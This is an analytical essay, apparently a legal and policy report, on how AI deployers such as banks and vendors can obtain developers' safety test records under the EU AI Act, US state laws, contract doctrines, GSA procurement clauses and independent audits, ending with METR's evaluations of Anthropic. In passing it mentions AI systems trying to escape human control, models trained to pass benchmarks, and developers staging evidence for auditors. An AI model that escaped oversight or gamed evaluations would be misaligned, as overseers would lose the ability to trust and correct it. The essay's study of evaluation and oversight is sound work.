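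The law still holds the tool's maker responsible for showing that the tool complies. Punzi and colleagues write that recruiters struggle to oversee a tool whose maker can't fully explain it, and that applicants who ask why they were rejected may get a poor answer. They conclude that the Act and the Code leave significant gaps, which written agreements should help fill. In particular, developers should state whether their model is suitable for high-risk use, and under what conditions.

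Their account of the gaps is mostly right. They wrongly describe Annex XII as a strict subset of Annex XI. Only Annex XII covers software versions, links with other hardware and software, and the maximum size of inputs and outputs, though none of these concerns testing. They are perhaps too harsh on the Code, given the 14-day right to request more information. Their evidence is limited to legal analysis and a simplified example, and they have not yet tested their questions on companies building such tools.

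Bargaining power is a harder problem for their proposal, and they count it among the developers' advantages. A developer strong enough to withhold information can also refuse a clause that requires it. Article 25(4) should help from December 2027, because the law will then require the developer to have an agreement too. But the vendor also breaks the law if it sells the tool without one, and a large developer can do without one vendor far more easily than the vendor can do without the model. The developer may therefore need to offer only a standard agreement that contains little more than Annex XII requires.

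### Complaints to the AI Office

Under Osborne Clarke's text of the Act, a downstream provider that gets too little information from a developer can lodge a complaint, setting out the facts and the provision it thinks the developer broke. The Commission can then demand the developer's documents. If those aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules or giving the Commission misleading information.

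The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use formal powers when those discussions fail.

A complaint could therefore lead someone with access to the records to check them, which no standard contract clause achieves. But the Act doesn't entitle the vendor to see what the Commission finds. National authorities assessing a high-risk system built on another company's model can also obtain the developer's documentation through the AI Office, so an official inspecting the vendor's recruitment tool may know more about the underlying model than the vendor does.

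### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It covers "frontier" models, which are trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The law excludes models below that threshold however capable they are, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computing power.

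Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. A system card with the same information meets this requirement. Developers may remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

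This is better for the vendor than Annex XII in one respect, because it includes results. But a catastrophic risk means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Although the definition includes theft by deception that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, a model that cheated the bank's customers out of $2 million would cause only 1/500 of the damage needed to reach the threshold.

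SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not mislead the public about whether they follow their framework. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The penalty for a large developer is up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the Californian law closely after amendments. Developers above the same revenue threshold must publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines for failing to report or for false statements reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that. Here, too, the attorney general enforces the law and customers can't sue under it. (Neither state requires independent audits, as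 Illinois will from 2028.)

These penalties are small for companies of this size. For the developer that saves $2 million by skipping its tests and has a 10% chance of being caught, one violation in California adds at most $100,000 to the expected cost of lying. If the developer's worldwide turnover is $10 billion, the maximum EU fine is $300 million, which adds at most $30 million to that cost. Both figures assume the maximum penalty, which is doubtful in the EU's case. SB 53 may deter lying more through its protection for employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations, because it raises the chance that a lie is discovered.

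### Relying on a published report

A vendor can read the Californian report before building anything, and it has reason to trust the report more than ordinary marketing because the law bans false statements. If the report is false, SB 53 gives the vendor no remedy, but the vendor could sue for fraud or, if it is a customer of Anthropic, rely on the company's promise to comply with the law. Developers must publish a report when they release a model, so Anthropic could hardly argue that this duty has nothing to do with providing the service.

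A better solution is for the vendor to ask the developer to warrant in the contract that its published report is accurate and not misleading, and that it describes the version the vendor receives. A developer would find it hard to justify refusing, since the law already forbids it from publishing a misleading report. The warranty would cover only what the report covers, so the vendor would have to negotiate separately for fraud tests.

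### Should sensitive results go only to regulators?

Schnurr suggests that developers sort information by sensitivity. They would publish general facts, share test procedures and performance with customers under confidentiality agreements, and give the most sensitive material, such as security weaknesses, to a regulator or a trusted third party. He acknowledges that Article 25(4) doesn't currently provide a legal basis for sending information to a regulator instead of the vendor.

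There is a strong case for having regulators review test results that would be dangerous to share widely. A developer with ten thousand customers can't send them all a transcript showing how to defeat its safeguards and expect the transcript to stay secret. The AI Office is a single recipient with a legal duty of confidentiality. It can also compare developers' methods and order changes, neither of which a vendor can do.

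The AI Office doesn't approve models before release. If it has received a report and hasn't objected, the vendor can't tell whether the Office's experts were satisfied or haven't read it yet. The Office also looks for dangers on a European scale and knows nothing about the vendor's instructions to the model or the tool that changes customers' addresses.

How much this matters depends on what the vendor would do with the results. The exact score on a biological weapons test would probably change nothing about a card assistant, so the vendor loses little if only regulators see it. But if the model gives usable help with fraud in 8% of attempts in Polish and 1% in English, the vendor can delay the Polish launch, add a filter or have a person approve every change of address. The developer has a reason not to publish those figures, since a fraudster who saw them would know to write in Polish.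 That doesn't justify withholding them from a vendor that has signed a confidentiality agreement.

With almost no effort, the AI Office could also make the secret results more useful to vendors by telling them whether it has received evaluation results for a named version of a model and whether it has reviewed them. This would reveal nothing about the tests themselves, but the AI Act doesn't require the Office to do it.

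## Can a clause reach a developer with whom the deployer has no contract?

The AI Act gives most of its rights to the vendor. The bank has a contract only with the vendor, the vendor has one with the cloud host, and the host has one with the developer. Under the rule of privity, a contract normally binds only the parties that made it, and only they can enforce it. If the bank and the vendor wrote into their contract that the model's developer must hand over its test records, the developer could ignore it. The bank also could not enforce the host's contract with the developer, even if that contract contained the promise the bank wanted.

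Under the doctrine of privity, a contract generally binds only its parties, and only they can enforce it. This protects companies from duties they never agreed to, but it causes problems in long supply chains, where a deployer may have no contract with the developer. Lawyers work around it with flow-down clauses, direct agreements and third-party rights.

### Flow-down clauses

A flow-down clause obliges a supplier to put the same duties into its contracts with its own suppliers. The bank's might read:

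> The Supplier must ensure that every company that supplies an AI model for the Service, directly or through others, agrees to provide the test records listed in Schedule 1 for the Bank's use, and imposes the same duty on its own suppliers. The Supplier is liable for any such company's failure as if it were the Supplier's own.

If everyone complies, the vendor gets the host's agreement, the host gets the developer's, and the records come back to the bank through the same chain. If the developer breaks its promise, the bank still can't sue the developer. It has to claim against the vendor, which claims against the host, which claims against the developer. Without the last sentence of the clause, a vendor that had collected the right signatures could argue that it had kept its promise.

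Companies already use flow-down clauses for personal data. Under the GDPR, a company that processes data for a customer must impose the same data protection duties on any sub-processor (another company it brings in to help), and it remains liable if the sub-processor fails to meet them. Hosts and developers therefore expect such terms in their contracts, but no equivalent law requires them to accept a flow-down clause about safety tests.

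The small vendor in the example accepted the host's standard terms with a click, so it can't add anything to them. An honest vendor would therefore strike out the bank's clause. If the vendor signs the clause anyway, it is in breach from the first day, and the bank has a claim for damages but no test records.

Even if every company in the chain signs, the arrangement has drawbacks. The bank gets only what every contract permits, so if the developer lets the host share test records with "direct customers", the bank has no right to read them, although the vendor does. The bank may also learn of changes late. If each company must pass on news of a model change within seven days of learning about it, the bank may hear 21 days after the developer knew. And if the vendor goes out of business, the bank loses the only company it could claim against.

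DeepL, a translation company, tells financial customers that it cannot grant audit rights over its sub-processors. Audit rights are much better established for data processing than for safety tests, and financial customers' regulators insist on them. If DeepL can't offer ordinary audit rights to these customers, a small vendor is unlikely to win the right to inspect a developer's fraud tests.

DataRobot, whose platform companies use to build and run AI systems, and BRYTER, which sells automation software to legal teams, pass on developers' documents or terms. This is not the same as passing on a right to inspect. A document such as a system card may describe some tests, but the bank could usually have downloaded it without the vendor's help. A developer's terms may only add to the bank's duties. A usage policy, for instance, restricts what the bank may do with the model but doesn't describe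 how anyone tested it.

### Direct agreements

The construction industry has a neater solution, the collateral warranty. A building's owner hires a main contractor, which hires a specialist to design the lifts. The owner has no contract with the specialist, so it asks for a short separate one in which the specialist promises that it has designed the lifts with proper care. If the lifts fail, the owner can sue the specialist directly, even if the main contractor has gone bankrupt.

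The bank could ask the developer for a similar agreement covering the test records for whichever version the vendor uses. The records would no longer have to pass through two companies that may not understand them. But the developer would need a reason to sign. If it has 10,000 business customers and each sells to 50 companies, it could face half a million requests for direct agreements, mostly from companies that pay it nothing.

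A bank that already buys from the developer is in a better position because it could use its contract renewal to ask for the test records of every version it depends on, including those it uses through vendors. Many banks probably have a contract with the developer behind their vendor's product, since OpenAI supplied most of the firms in the Cambridge survey.

English courts have occasionally found an unwritten direct contract between two parties. In *Shanklin Pier v Detel Products* (1951), a pier's owner had hired contractors to repaint it. A paint maker assured the owner that its paint would last seven to ten years, so the owner told the contractors to buy it. The paint lasted about three months. The owner had bought nothing from the paint maker, but the court held that they had a separate contract, in which the paint maker gave its assurance in return for the owner having the contractors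 use the paint.

The bank could do what the pier's owner did, but in writing. Before choosing the vendor's product, it would ask the developer whether it had run particular fraud tests on the version the product would use. If the developer said yes, the bank would make the vendor's use of that version a condition of the sale, and tell the developer so. A general statement on the developer's website would be weaker evidence of a contract, because the developer didn't address it to the bank to win a particular sale.

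### Third-party rights

Two companies can also agree to let a third enforce their contract. In England, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 allows this where the contract expressly provides for it. The third party can also enforce a term that purports to benefit it, unless the contract shows that the parties didn't intend this. The contract has to identify the third party by name, class or description. The host and the developer could therefore give "any business that uses the Model through a customer of the Host" a right to see test records, without knowing that the bank exists.

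When a third party tries to enforce a contract, California courts ask, among other things, whether benefiting that party was a motivating purpose of the contract. A developer that licenses its model to a host mainly wants to sell the model, so a bank that deploys the model through the host would struggle to base a claim on general wording. The bank would need a clause that clearly gave it the right to enforce the contract.

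A clause giving third parties rights under the host's contract with the developer would suit safety testing well, since a single sentence could cover every bank on the host's platform. But the host and the developer would both have to want it, and commercial contracts routinely exclude third-party rights because neither side wants to be sued by outsiders. The bank takes no part in the negotiations and probably can't read the finished contract to check whether it has any rights.

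### Should information pass through the chain or around it?

A legislature can create duties between companies that have no contract. Article 25(4) of the AI Act, which requires written agreements for high-risk systems, may do this for the vendor's recruitment tool. If the tool uses a model through a cloud host, it's unclear whether the developer must have a written agreement with the vendor or only the host must.

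Schnurr compares two arrangements. In a "bilateral" arrangement, every supplier gives its information directly to the maker of the high-risk system, however many companies stand between them. In a "sequential" arrangement, the developer informs the host and the host informs the vendor. Schnurr recommends the sequential arrangement, although the wording of Article 25(4) favours the bilateral one, because it mentions only agreements between the system's maker and its suppliers, and none between one supplier and another.

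He does so because he thinks direct agreements become unworkable as chains grow. The vendor can't contract with a company it can't identify, or with one that doesn't know anyone is using its product. Even in a short chain, the company in the middle may not know everything about the model. His example is Microsoft, whose Copilot assistant uses OpenAI's models.

His hardest case is an agentic system assembled from several specialised agents. A financial adviser might combine agents for data analysis, trading analysis, execution and risk evaluation, each running on its own model. The system might also consult a search engine. That connection exists only while the system is running, so the search company may not know that it has become a supplier to a high-risk system, and nobody could have signed an agreement with it in advance.

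With chain-based exchange, each company deals only with suppliers it already knows. When a supplier changes, only the companies next to it in the chain need new agreements. Companies also have a much stronger commercial reason to answer questions from their own customers than from strangers.

Schnurr proposes that each agreement cover two kinds of exchange. Suppliers would send some information unprompted, such as news of an update that could affect safety, because the customer may not know to ask for it. They would supply other information on request, for example when the customer is investigating an incident. He also wants companies to pass incident reports up the chain, so that a developer who learns of an incident in one product can warn the makers of other products that use the same model. The arrangement depends on the companies in the middle passing information on promptly and accurately.

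For the most sensitive material, Schnurr's route through a regulator or a trusted private third party would bypass the chain. Sending information to a regulator changes whom the supplier owes it to, so he thinks that option would need official guidance. Companies could arrange the third-party route by contract, because the third party would only check the information and would still give its assurance to the system's maker. For instance, a developer might let one inspector read its transcripts and tell every vendor whether the fraud tests covered Polish.

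### A gap in the proposal

Schnurr then proposes limiting duties under Article 25(4) to suppliers that have a direct contract with the maker of the high-risk system "concerning that system". He wants to stop rules written for high-risk systems from spreading to every company that sells a digital service.

For the recruitment tool, Article 25(4) requires help from the host, which has a contract with the vendor but didn't test the model. The developer has the test records, but it owes the vendor nothing under that article because they have no contract. If the developer refuses to give the host the records, the host has nothing to share.

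Schnurr writes that Article 25(4) largely doesn't address exchanges further up the chain, which depend on each supplier's own contracts, and he asks regulators for guidance on how its requirements should pass from one supplier to the next. But guidance can't oblige a developer to do something that, on his reading, the law doesn't require. Article 53 applies whether or not the developer and the vendor have a contract, but the documents it entitles the vendor to receive needn't include evaluation results.

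Even the host might fall outside Article 25(4). Its contract with the vendor is probably a standard agreement for access to dozens of models, and it could deny that this is a contract "concerning" a recruitment tool. A developer could also avoid the article by selling to makers of high-risk systems only through hosts.

Schnurr's concern for unsuspecting suppliers is fair when the supplier is a search engine that an agent happens to consult. It is much less convincing for developers of general-purpose models, who know that other companies build products on them. The Act also treats these developers more strictly than other suppliers, since they can't use its open-source exemption. It would be odd for the law to cover a developer that gives its model away to anyone but exempt one that sells through a cloud host.

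He also finds some support for chain-based exchange in recital 88, which refers to inputs "incorporated by the provider into the AI system". But a vendor that picks a model from a host's catalogue and builds a recruitment tool around it has incorporated that model, so if anything the recital seems to support a duty on the developer in this case.

A different limit would meet most of his concerns. The developer's duty could begin only when the maker of a high-risk system writes to the developer, describes the system and names the model version. The developer would then know about the high-risk use, and could still decline requests unrelated to the Act.

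CERRE takes support or input from companies such as Microsoft, and discusses each draft in the series in private meetings with its corporate members, regulators, EU institutions and civil society groups. It states that none of them is responsible for the contents. Limiting the duty to direct partners would suit large developers that sell through others. It would suit Microsoft less as an intermediary, because a company that resells OpenAI's models would have to collect OpenAI's information and answer for any gaps in it.

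### What the US government asked for

If bargaining power is the main obstacle, the US government should do better than any bank. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts through which federal agencies buy, and in 2026 it wrote clause 552.239-7001 for purchases of large language models. Every contractor selling such a model to the government through GSA has to accept the clause, so a developer can't avoid its terms by switching to a contractor that doesn't ask for them.

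GSA published a first draft in March and a second in June. It then issued the final text as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that officials could use the clause at once and had to use it in new contracts from 19 October. They can choose whether to add it to existing contracts.

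The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), had the widest reach. It defined a "service provider" as any company outside the contract that "directly or indirectly provides, operates, or licenses an AI system", whether or not it was a subcontractor, and made the contractor responsible for each one's compliance. If the government replaced the bank in the example, the vendor would be responsible for both the host and the developer. The draft didn't bind the developer, which hadn't signed anything, but it gave the vendor a strong reason to get the developer's signature.

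The contractor also had to supply, on request, documents showing compliance, including system cards or their equivalent, known limitations, performance metrics, and anything else the government needed to evaluate the system's risks. That last item might have covered safety evaluation results. However, the contractor had to supply only "existing commercial documentation or disclosures", which probably means documents that suppliers already give to customers, so a developer that kept its fraud tests private could have continued to do so.

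### What contractors objected to

In the Coalition for Government Procurement's *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), contractors' objections to the March draft included having to answer for companies they didn't control. The June draft replaced the single "service provider" role with four: developer, service provider, integrator and operator. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes the June draft as extending duties through the whole supply chain, including to companies outside the main contract.

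The duty to pass the clause on to developers, known as flow-down, caused particular trouble for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. A contractor may use such a model without speaking to its developer, so it has nobody to pass the clause on to. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, called the flow-down duties for these developers unworkable. ACT's *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) asked GSA to exclude open-weight developers that host no service. The Business Software Alliance (2026) thought that even companies providing models as a service would probably be unable to comply.

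The contractors were right about open-weight models, because a developer that releases its model online for free has no reason to sign a contract with each company that downloads it. Their argument is weaker for a developer that sells access through a host, since a contract exists at every step and the host could ask for new terms.

Nvidia proposed a different principle, quoted by Will: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’*, reports that Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. Will (2026), *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that complaints from Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others also covered the possible exclusion of open-source AI and the "unbiased AI principles", which concern truthfulness and political neutrality.

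GSA largely adopted Nvidia's principle. The table draws on the March text, Will's reporting, Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) for the June draft, and Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) for the final text.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies covered besides the contractor | Any "service provider", even if it isn't a subcontractor | Developers, service providers, integrators and operators | Subcontractors that handle government data |
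| Contractor's duty to vet them | No separate duty; the contractor answers for their compliance | "Due diligence" | "Best efforts" to conduct due diligence, with a record of it |
| Documentation | Existing commercial documents, including system cards | An exception for trade secrets | On request, documents and testing methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles" |
| Suspending use of the model | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | At any time |
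| Contractor's liability for decommissioning after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Capped | Capped at 25% of the order |

### Which developers the final clause covers

Making duties follow the data protects data well but works badly for verifying safety tests, because the company that ran the tests is the model's developer, which may not handle the data. Wiley reports that the final clause must flow down to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor a model that processes government data. This does not cover every developer, because the final text defines a subcontractor as a company that supplies goods or services in connection with the contract and "processes, transmits, or handles Government Data".

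In the bank's chain, the model runs on the host's servers, so the host handles the questions and answers. A developer that only licenses its model to the host may never see them. It apparently isn't a subcontractor under this definition, even though it trained the model and holds all the test records. If the developer ran the same version on its own servers, it would handle the data and the clause would cover it. Two agencies using identical models could therefore have different rights, depending on whose servers the models ran on. The March draft would have covered the developer in both cases.

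Contractors must use their flow-down terms, attestations from subcontractors, and due diligence records to show that they comply with the final clause. An attestation proves at most that the signer complied with the clause, so a host could sign one truthfully without knowing whether anybody had tested the model for fraud.

GSA may also have limited room to require more certifications. Under *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), its acquisition regulation must not require a contractor to provide a certification unless a particular federal statute allows it. Having the contractor collect attestations from subcontractors arguably avoids that rule, but a term that made the contractor itself certify a developer's safety tests might not.

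### Notice of changes and the government's own tests

The government did better on model changes. Under the final clause, the contractor must report within seven calendar days any material change that materially increases bias in the outputs, weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, makes the outputs less truthful, or worsens the model's performance. Unlike the notice duty in OpenAI's 2025 standard agreement, this requirement covers an update that makes a model more likely to write fraud scripts.

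The contractor still has to know about the change. If it gets the model through a host and the flow-down terms don't cover the developer, the clause doesn't require the developer to tell anyone that its new version refuses fewer requests. The contractor might find out from the system card or from its own users. Under the March draft, the seven days started only when the contractor identified the change, so a contractor that didn't look for changes would not have missed the deadline.

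That draft also required the notice to include the purpose of the change, any new limitations, and "the evaluation approach used". This was the closest the draft came to requiring evidence that someone had tested a particular version. The requirement applied only to changes that made the model worse in one of the listed ways, so if the developer believed an update was harmless, no one would have had to describe the tests behind that belief.

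The March draft required the contractor to make reasonable efforts to give the government access to a replacement model alongside the old one. The overlap was to last at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The government could test the system at any time with its own benchmarks, and the contractor had to provide tools for running them automatically. The government could keep the benchmarks secret, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass them.

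The final clause keeps the government's right to run automated assessments for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors". The tests apply to the system that officials use, which is the hardest part of the chain for a developer to test in advance. Such testing was especially important under the March draft, which barred the system from refusing requests on the basis of the contractor's or a service provider's discretionary policies. A developer's published results on how often its model refuses dangerous requests would have been a poor guide to a model with some of those refusals switched off.

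### Does any term require proof of safety testing?

None of the terms that Wiley and Will report from the final clause requires a developer to prove that it ran safety evaluations before release. The closest is a duty to supply testing methods on request, but these relate to the "unbiased AI principles". A developer could therefore fully document how it tests for political slant and disclose nothing about how it tests for fraud, cyberattacks or weapons. The government may also test for safety itself, which might show an agency that a model is unsafe but not whether the developer already knew.

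Most of the clause is about data. GSA changed its title from safeguarding AI systems to safeguarding the data within them. During the summer, an essay in Lawfare complained that the draft left "government usage context" undefined, although the reach of its data protections partly depends on that term. GSA later added a definition. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, quoted by Will, praised the final terms as a stronger foundation "for safeguarding government data in AI systems".

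The clause is an imperfect test of whether buyers can get safety evaluations, because GSA never directly asked for them. The evidence on reaching companies outside the contract is more discouraging. GSA asked for responsibility over the whole chain, but contractors objected, and GSA narrowed the requirement to companies that handle its data. A bank with a fraction of GSA's purchasing power is unlikely to get further by asking its vendor for the same thing.

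The bank might do better with terms that don't depend on the developer. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, advises private buyers to copy the GSA clause's combination of notice of model changes, access to the new model and the buyer's own tests, but not to assume they have GSA's bargaining power. The bank could ask its vendor to announce each new version, offer it alongside the old one for a month, and let the bank test both on its own fraud requests. The vendor can promise this without the developer's signature, provided the host keeps the old version running and no one's terms forbid the tests.

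## Can an independent auditor check what the customer cannot?

Even a bank that tests each new version on its own fraud requests won't learn what the developer found before release. An independent auditor could find out on the bank's behalf. The developer would show the auditor its test sets, transcripts and release decisions under a confidentiality agreement, and the auditor would publish an opinion that deployers could read instead of the records. The bank wouldn't need a contract with the developer to read the opinion, and the developer would have to share its secrets with one outsider instead of thousands.

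Sharing an auditor is also much cheaper. Suppose a thorough audit of one model version costs $1.5 million and the model has 10,000 business customers, so each customer's share is $150. If each customer sent its own auditor for $50,000, they would spend a total of $500 million to have the same files examined.

The auditor would compare dates and version numbers in the developer's logs and read the fraud test set, and might notice that every request was in English. It could regrade a few hundred transcripts and compare the published average with the results for each language. These checks would cover four of the five claims in the developer's assurance. The fifth, about the bank's own assistant, also depends on the vendor's instructions and tools.

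The disadvantage is that a shared auditor's mistakes affect every customer who relies on it. If the auditor overlooks the missing languages, 10,000 companies rely on the same bad opinion, and none of them has done its own check.

### AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for such audits. It covers "frontier" developers, whose systems are no more than a year behind the best. Auditors would use confidential information to verify these companies' claims about safety and security, and to evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards.

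An audit might be a quick reading of documents the developer picked, or a long investigation by people who assume the developer could be lying. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell which kind of audit was done.

| Level | Access and method | What a reader can conclude | Possible now? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Some confidential information, mostly about one system; heavy reliance on what the company supplies | The system has the stated properties, if the company's information is right | Yes, it matches the best current practice |
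| AAL-2 | More confidential information, covering the company as well as the system; less reliance on its statements | The same, with fewer facts taken on trust, plus a view of risks across the company | A near-term goal |
| AAL-3 | Auditors verify still more for themselves, across the company's systems and processes | Greater confidence, but serious deception remains possible | No |
| AAL-4 | The deepest access, with the fewest assumptions | The company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | No |

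If a developer skipped its fraud tests and invented a log, an auditor working at AAL-1 might find that the log agrees with the system card and report no problem. At AAL-2, the auditor might also interview the evaluators and look for the computing time that the tests should have used. The developer could still coach its staff and forge those records, and an auditor can rule that out only at AAL-4. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and AAL-2 for the most advanced, so for now a bank that relies on an audit is still trusting the developer not to have staged the evidence. But staging evidence would take far more people and effort than leaving a bad result out of a summary, so even a modest audit should deter the more common kind of dishonesty.

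Accountants have long struggled with an "expectations gap", the difference between what an audit establishes and what readers think it establishes. Investors may take a clean audit to mean that a business is sound, when the auditor's opinion is only that its accounts give a fair picture. A bank could likewise assume that someone had approved an "independently audited" model for use with customers, when the auditor had checked test dates and data security. The assurance levels should narrow this gap if auditors display them prominently. The paper also calls for reports with a standard structure that covers scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations.

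Audits also go out of date. Under the proposal, auditors would state the assumptions each finding depends on, and the finding would lapse automatically once one of them stopped being true. If the developer replaced its March version in May, the audit opinion would lapse then, and the vendor would know that nobody had audited the new version. Auditors would occasionally do deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, and would automatically monitor things that change daily.

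The proposed audits cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction. Bank fraud fits under misuse, so this scope is more useful to the bank than the EU Code's four mandatory risks. The plan excludes companies that only deploy models. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a company would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model, and that high-risk uses need separate assessments.

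Their recommendations include a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that inspects the auditors of American public companies. They also want accreditation for auditors, legal protection for good-faith safety research, government contracts that require audits, and money to make the two highest levels feasible. Deployers would gain some legal protection too, because a bank sued after an incident could cite a recognised audit as evidence that it had taken reasonable care.

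The paper describes a system that mostly doesn't exist yet, and it can't show how often an audit at any level would catch a false claim. Some authors work at organisations that evaluate models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would presumably benefit from more demand for audits.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because developers rarely make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. There is also no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. She is convincing about loss of control, which is her subject, but much of what the bank wants to know is simpler. An auditor can check a claim that on 3 March a named version gave usable help with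 fraud in 1% of 600 attempts. Judging whether those were the right 600 attempts is harder, and there the lack of an agreed method is a problem for the bank too.

### Contracts between evaluators and developers

Auditors and evaluators depend on contracts too. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant access through individually negotiated agreements that the public rarely sees, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. METR, a Californian nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of their AI systems, is unusual in publishing the main terms of its agreements. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. It then worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October.

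| Term | Four-company pilot | Assessment of Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Each company's most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning; confidential information about capabilities and monitoring | Internal data and about fifteen staff interviews; no use of unreleased models |
| Redactions | Companies could remove or anonymise any confidential information about themselves | Anthropic could remove any confidential information |
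| Telling readers about redactions | Only where METR judged them highly relevant to its conclusions | METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether findings depended on it |
| Control of the report | Companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right of approval | METR controlled its methods and conclusions |
| Withdrawal | Any company could leave silently before approving the use of its information | No equivalent right in METR's account |

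METR considers the pilot an improvement on earlier arrangements, some of which required it to submit reports for a company's approval, but it acknowledges weaknesses. Companies had the right to withdraw silently, so one that disliked its results could have left, and readers might never have known that it took part. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, explaining that its work depends on strong relationships with the companies.

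METR depends on developers for access to their models, not for payment. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and turns down donations made by frontier companies' employees or at their direction, though it does use large amounts of free model access. Donors had pledged about $71 million over the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. METR can therefore annoy a developer without losing its funding, but the developer could refuse it further access. A legal right of access would change this, but more donations wouldn't.

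Developers need to be able to trust evaluators with secrets. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are studying, and they refer to it by a codename. These precautions are reasonable given that attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR, which disclosed this in August, believes they reached nothing sensitive.

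Anthropic has since offered closer access, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access like that of employees and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Its conditions for evaluators include expertise, no equity in the company they evaluate, and no financial or operational dependence on it. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, adds that six METR staff received company hardware, a place to work, and access to nearly the same systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. Even without a veto, a developer can still decide how much of the evidence is published if it keeps the right to redact.

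The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that assess AI models, has proposed a standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for evaluators' independence, their access, and how openly they report. A vendor that lacks the expertise to negotiate such conditions could name the standard in its contract. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government, recommends reporting as transparently as possible, so that readers can judge an evaluation's quality and limits and other evaluators can repeat it where feasible. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, is more guarded. It supports outside assessments "where appropriate", which lets a developer decide that an assessment isn't appropriate.

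### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR reviewed how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. Faster research leaves less time to find and fix each new model's dangers, and Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for early warning. A bank buying a website assistant would be unlikely to ask about this first, but the reviews show in unusual detail what happens when an outsider compares a developer's public statement with its private evidence.

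In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic stated that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, and also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

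So the public report understated the acceleration without giving a false number. This might not have breached a signed warranty that the report contained no false statement, and a customer reading the report would have had no reason to be suspicious. Only someone who had read both versions could see the difference. The correction was also slow. METR published its review on 5 November, so a vendor that chose a model in September would have had only Anthropic's account.

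In a second document published the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR wouldn't have been surprised by a true rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one. Scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

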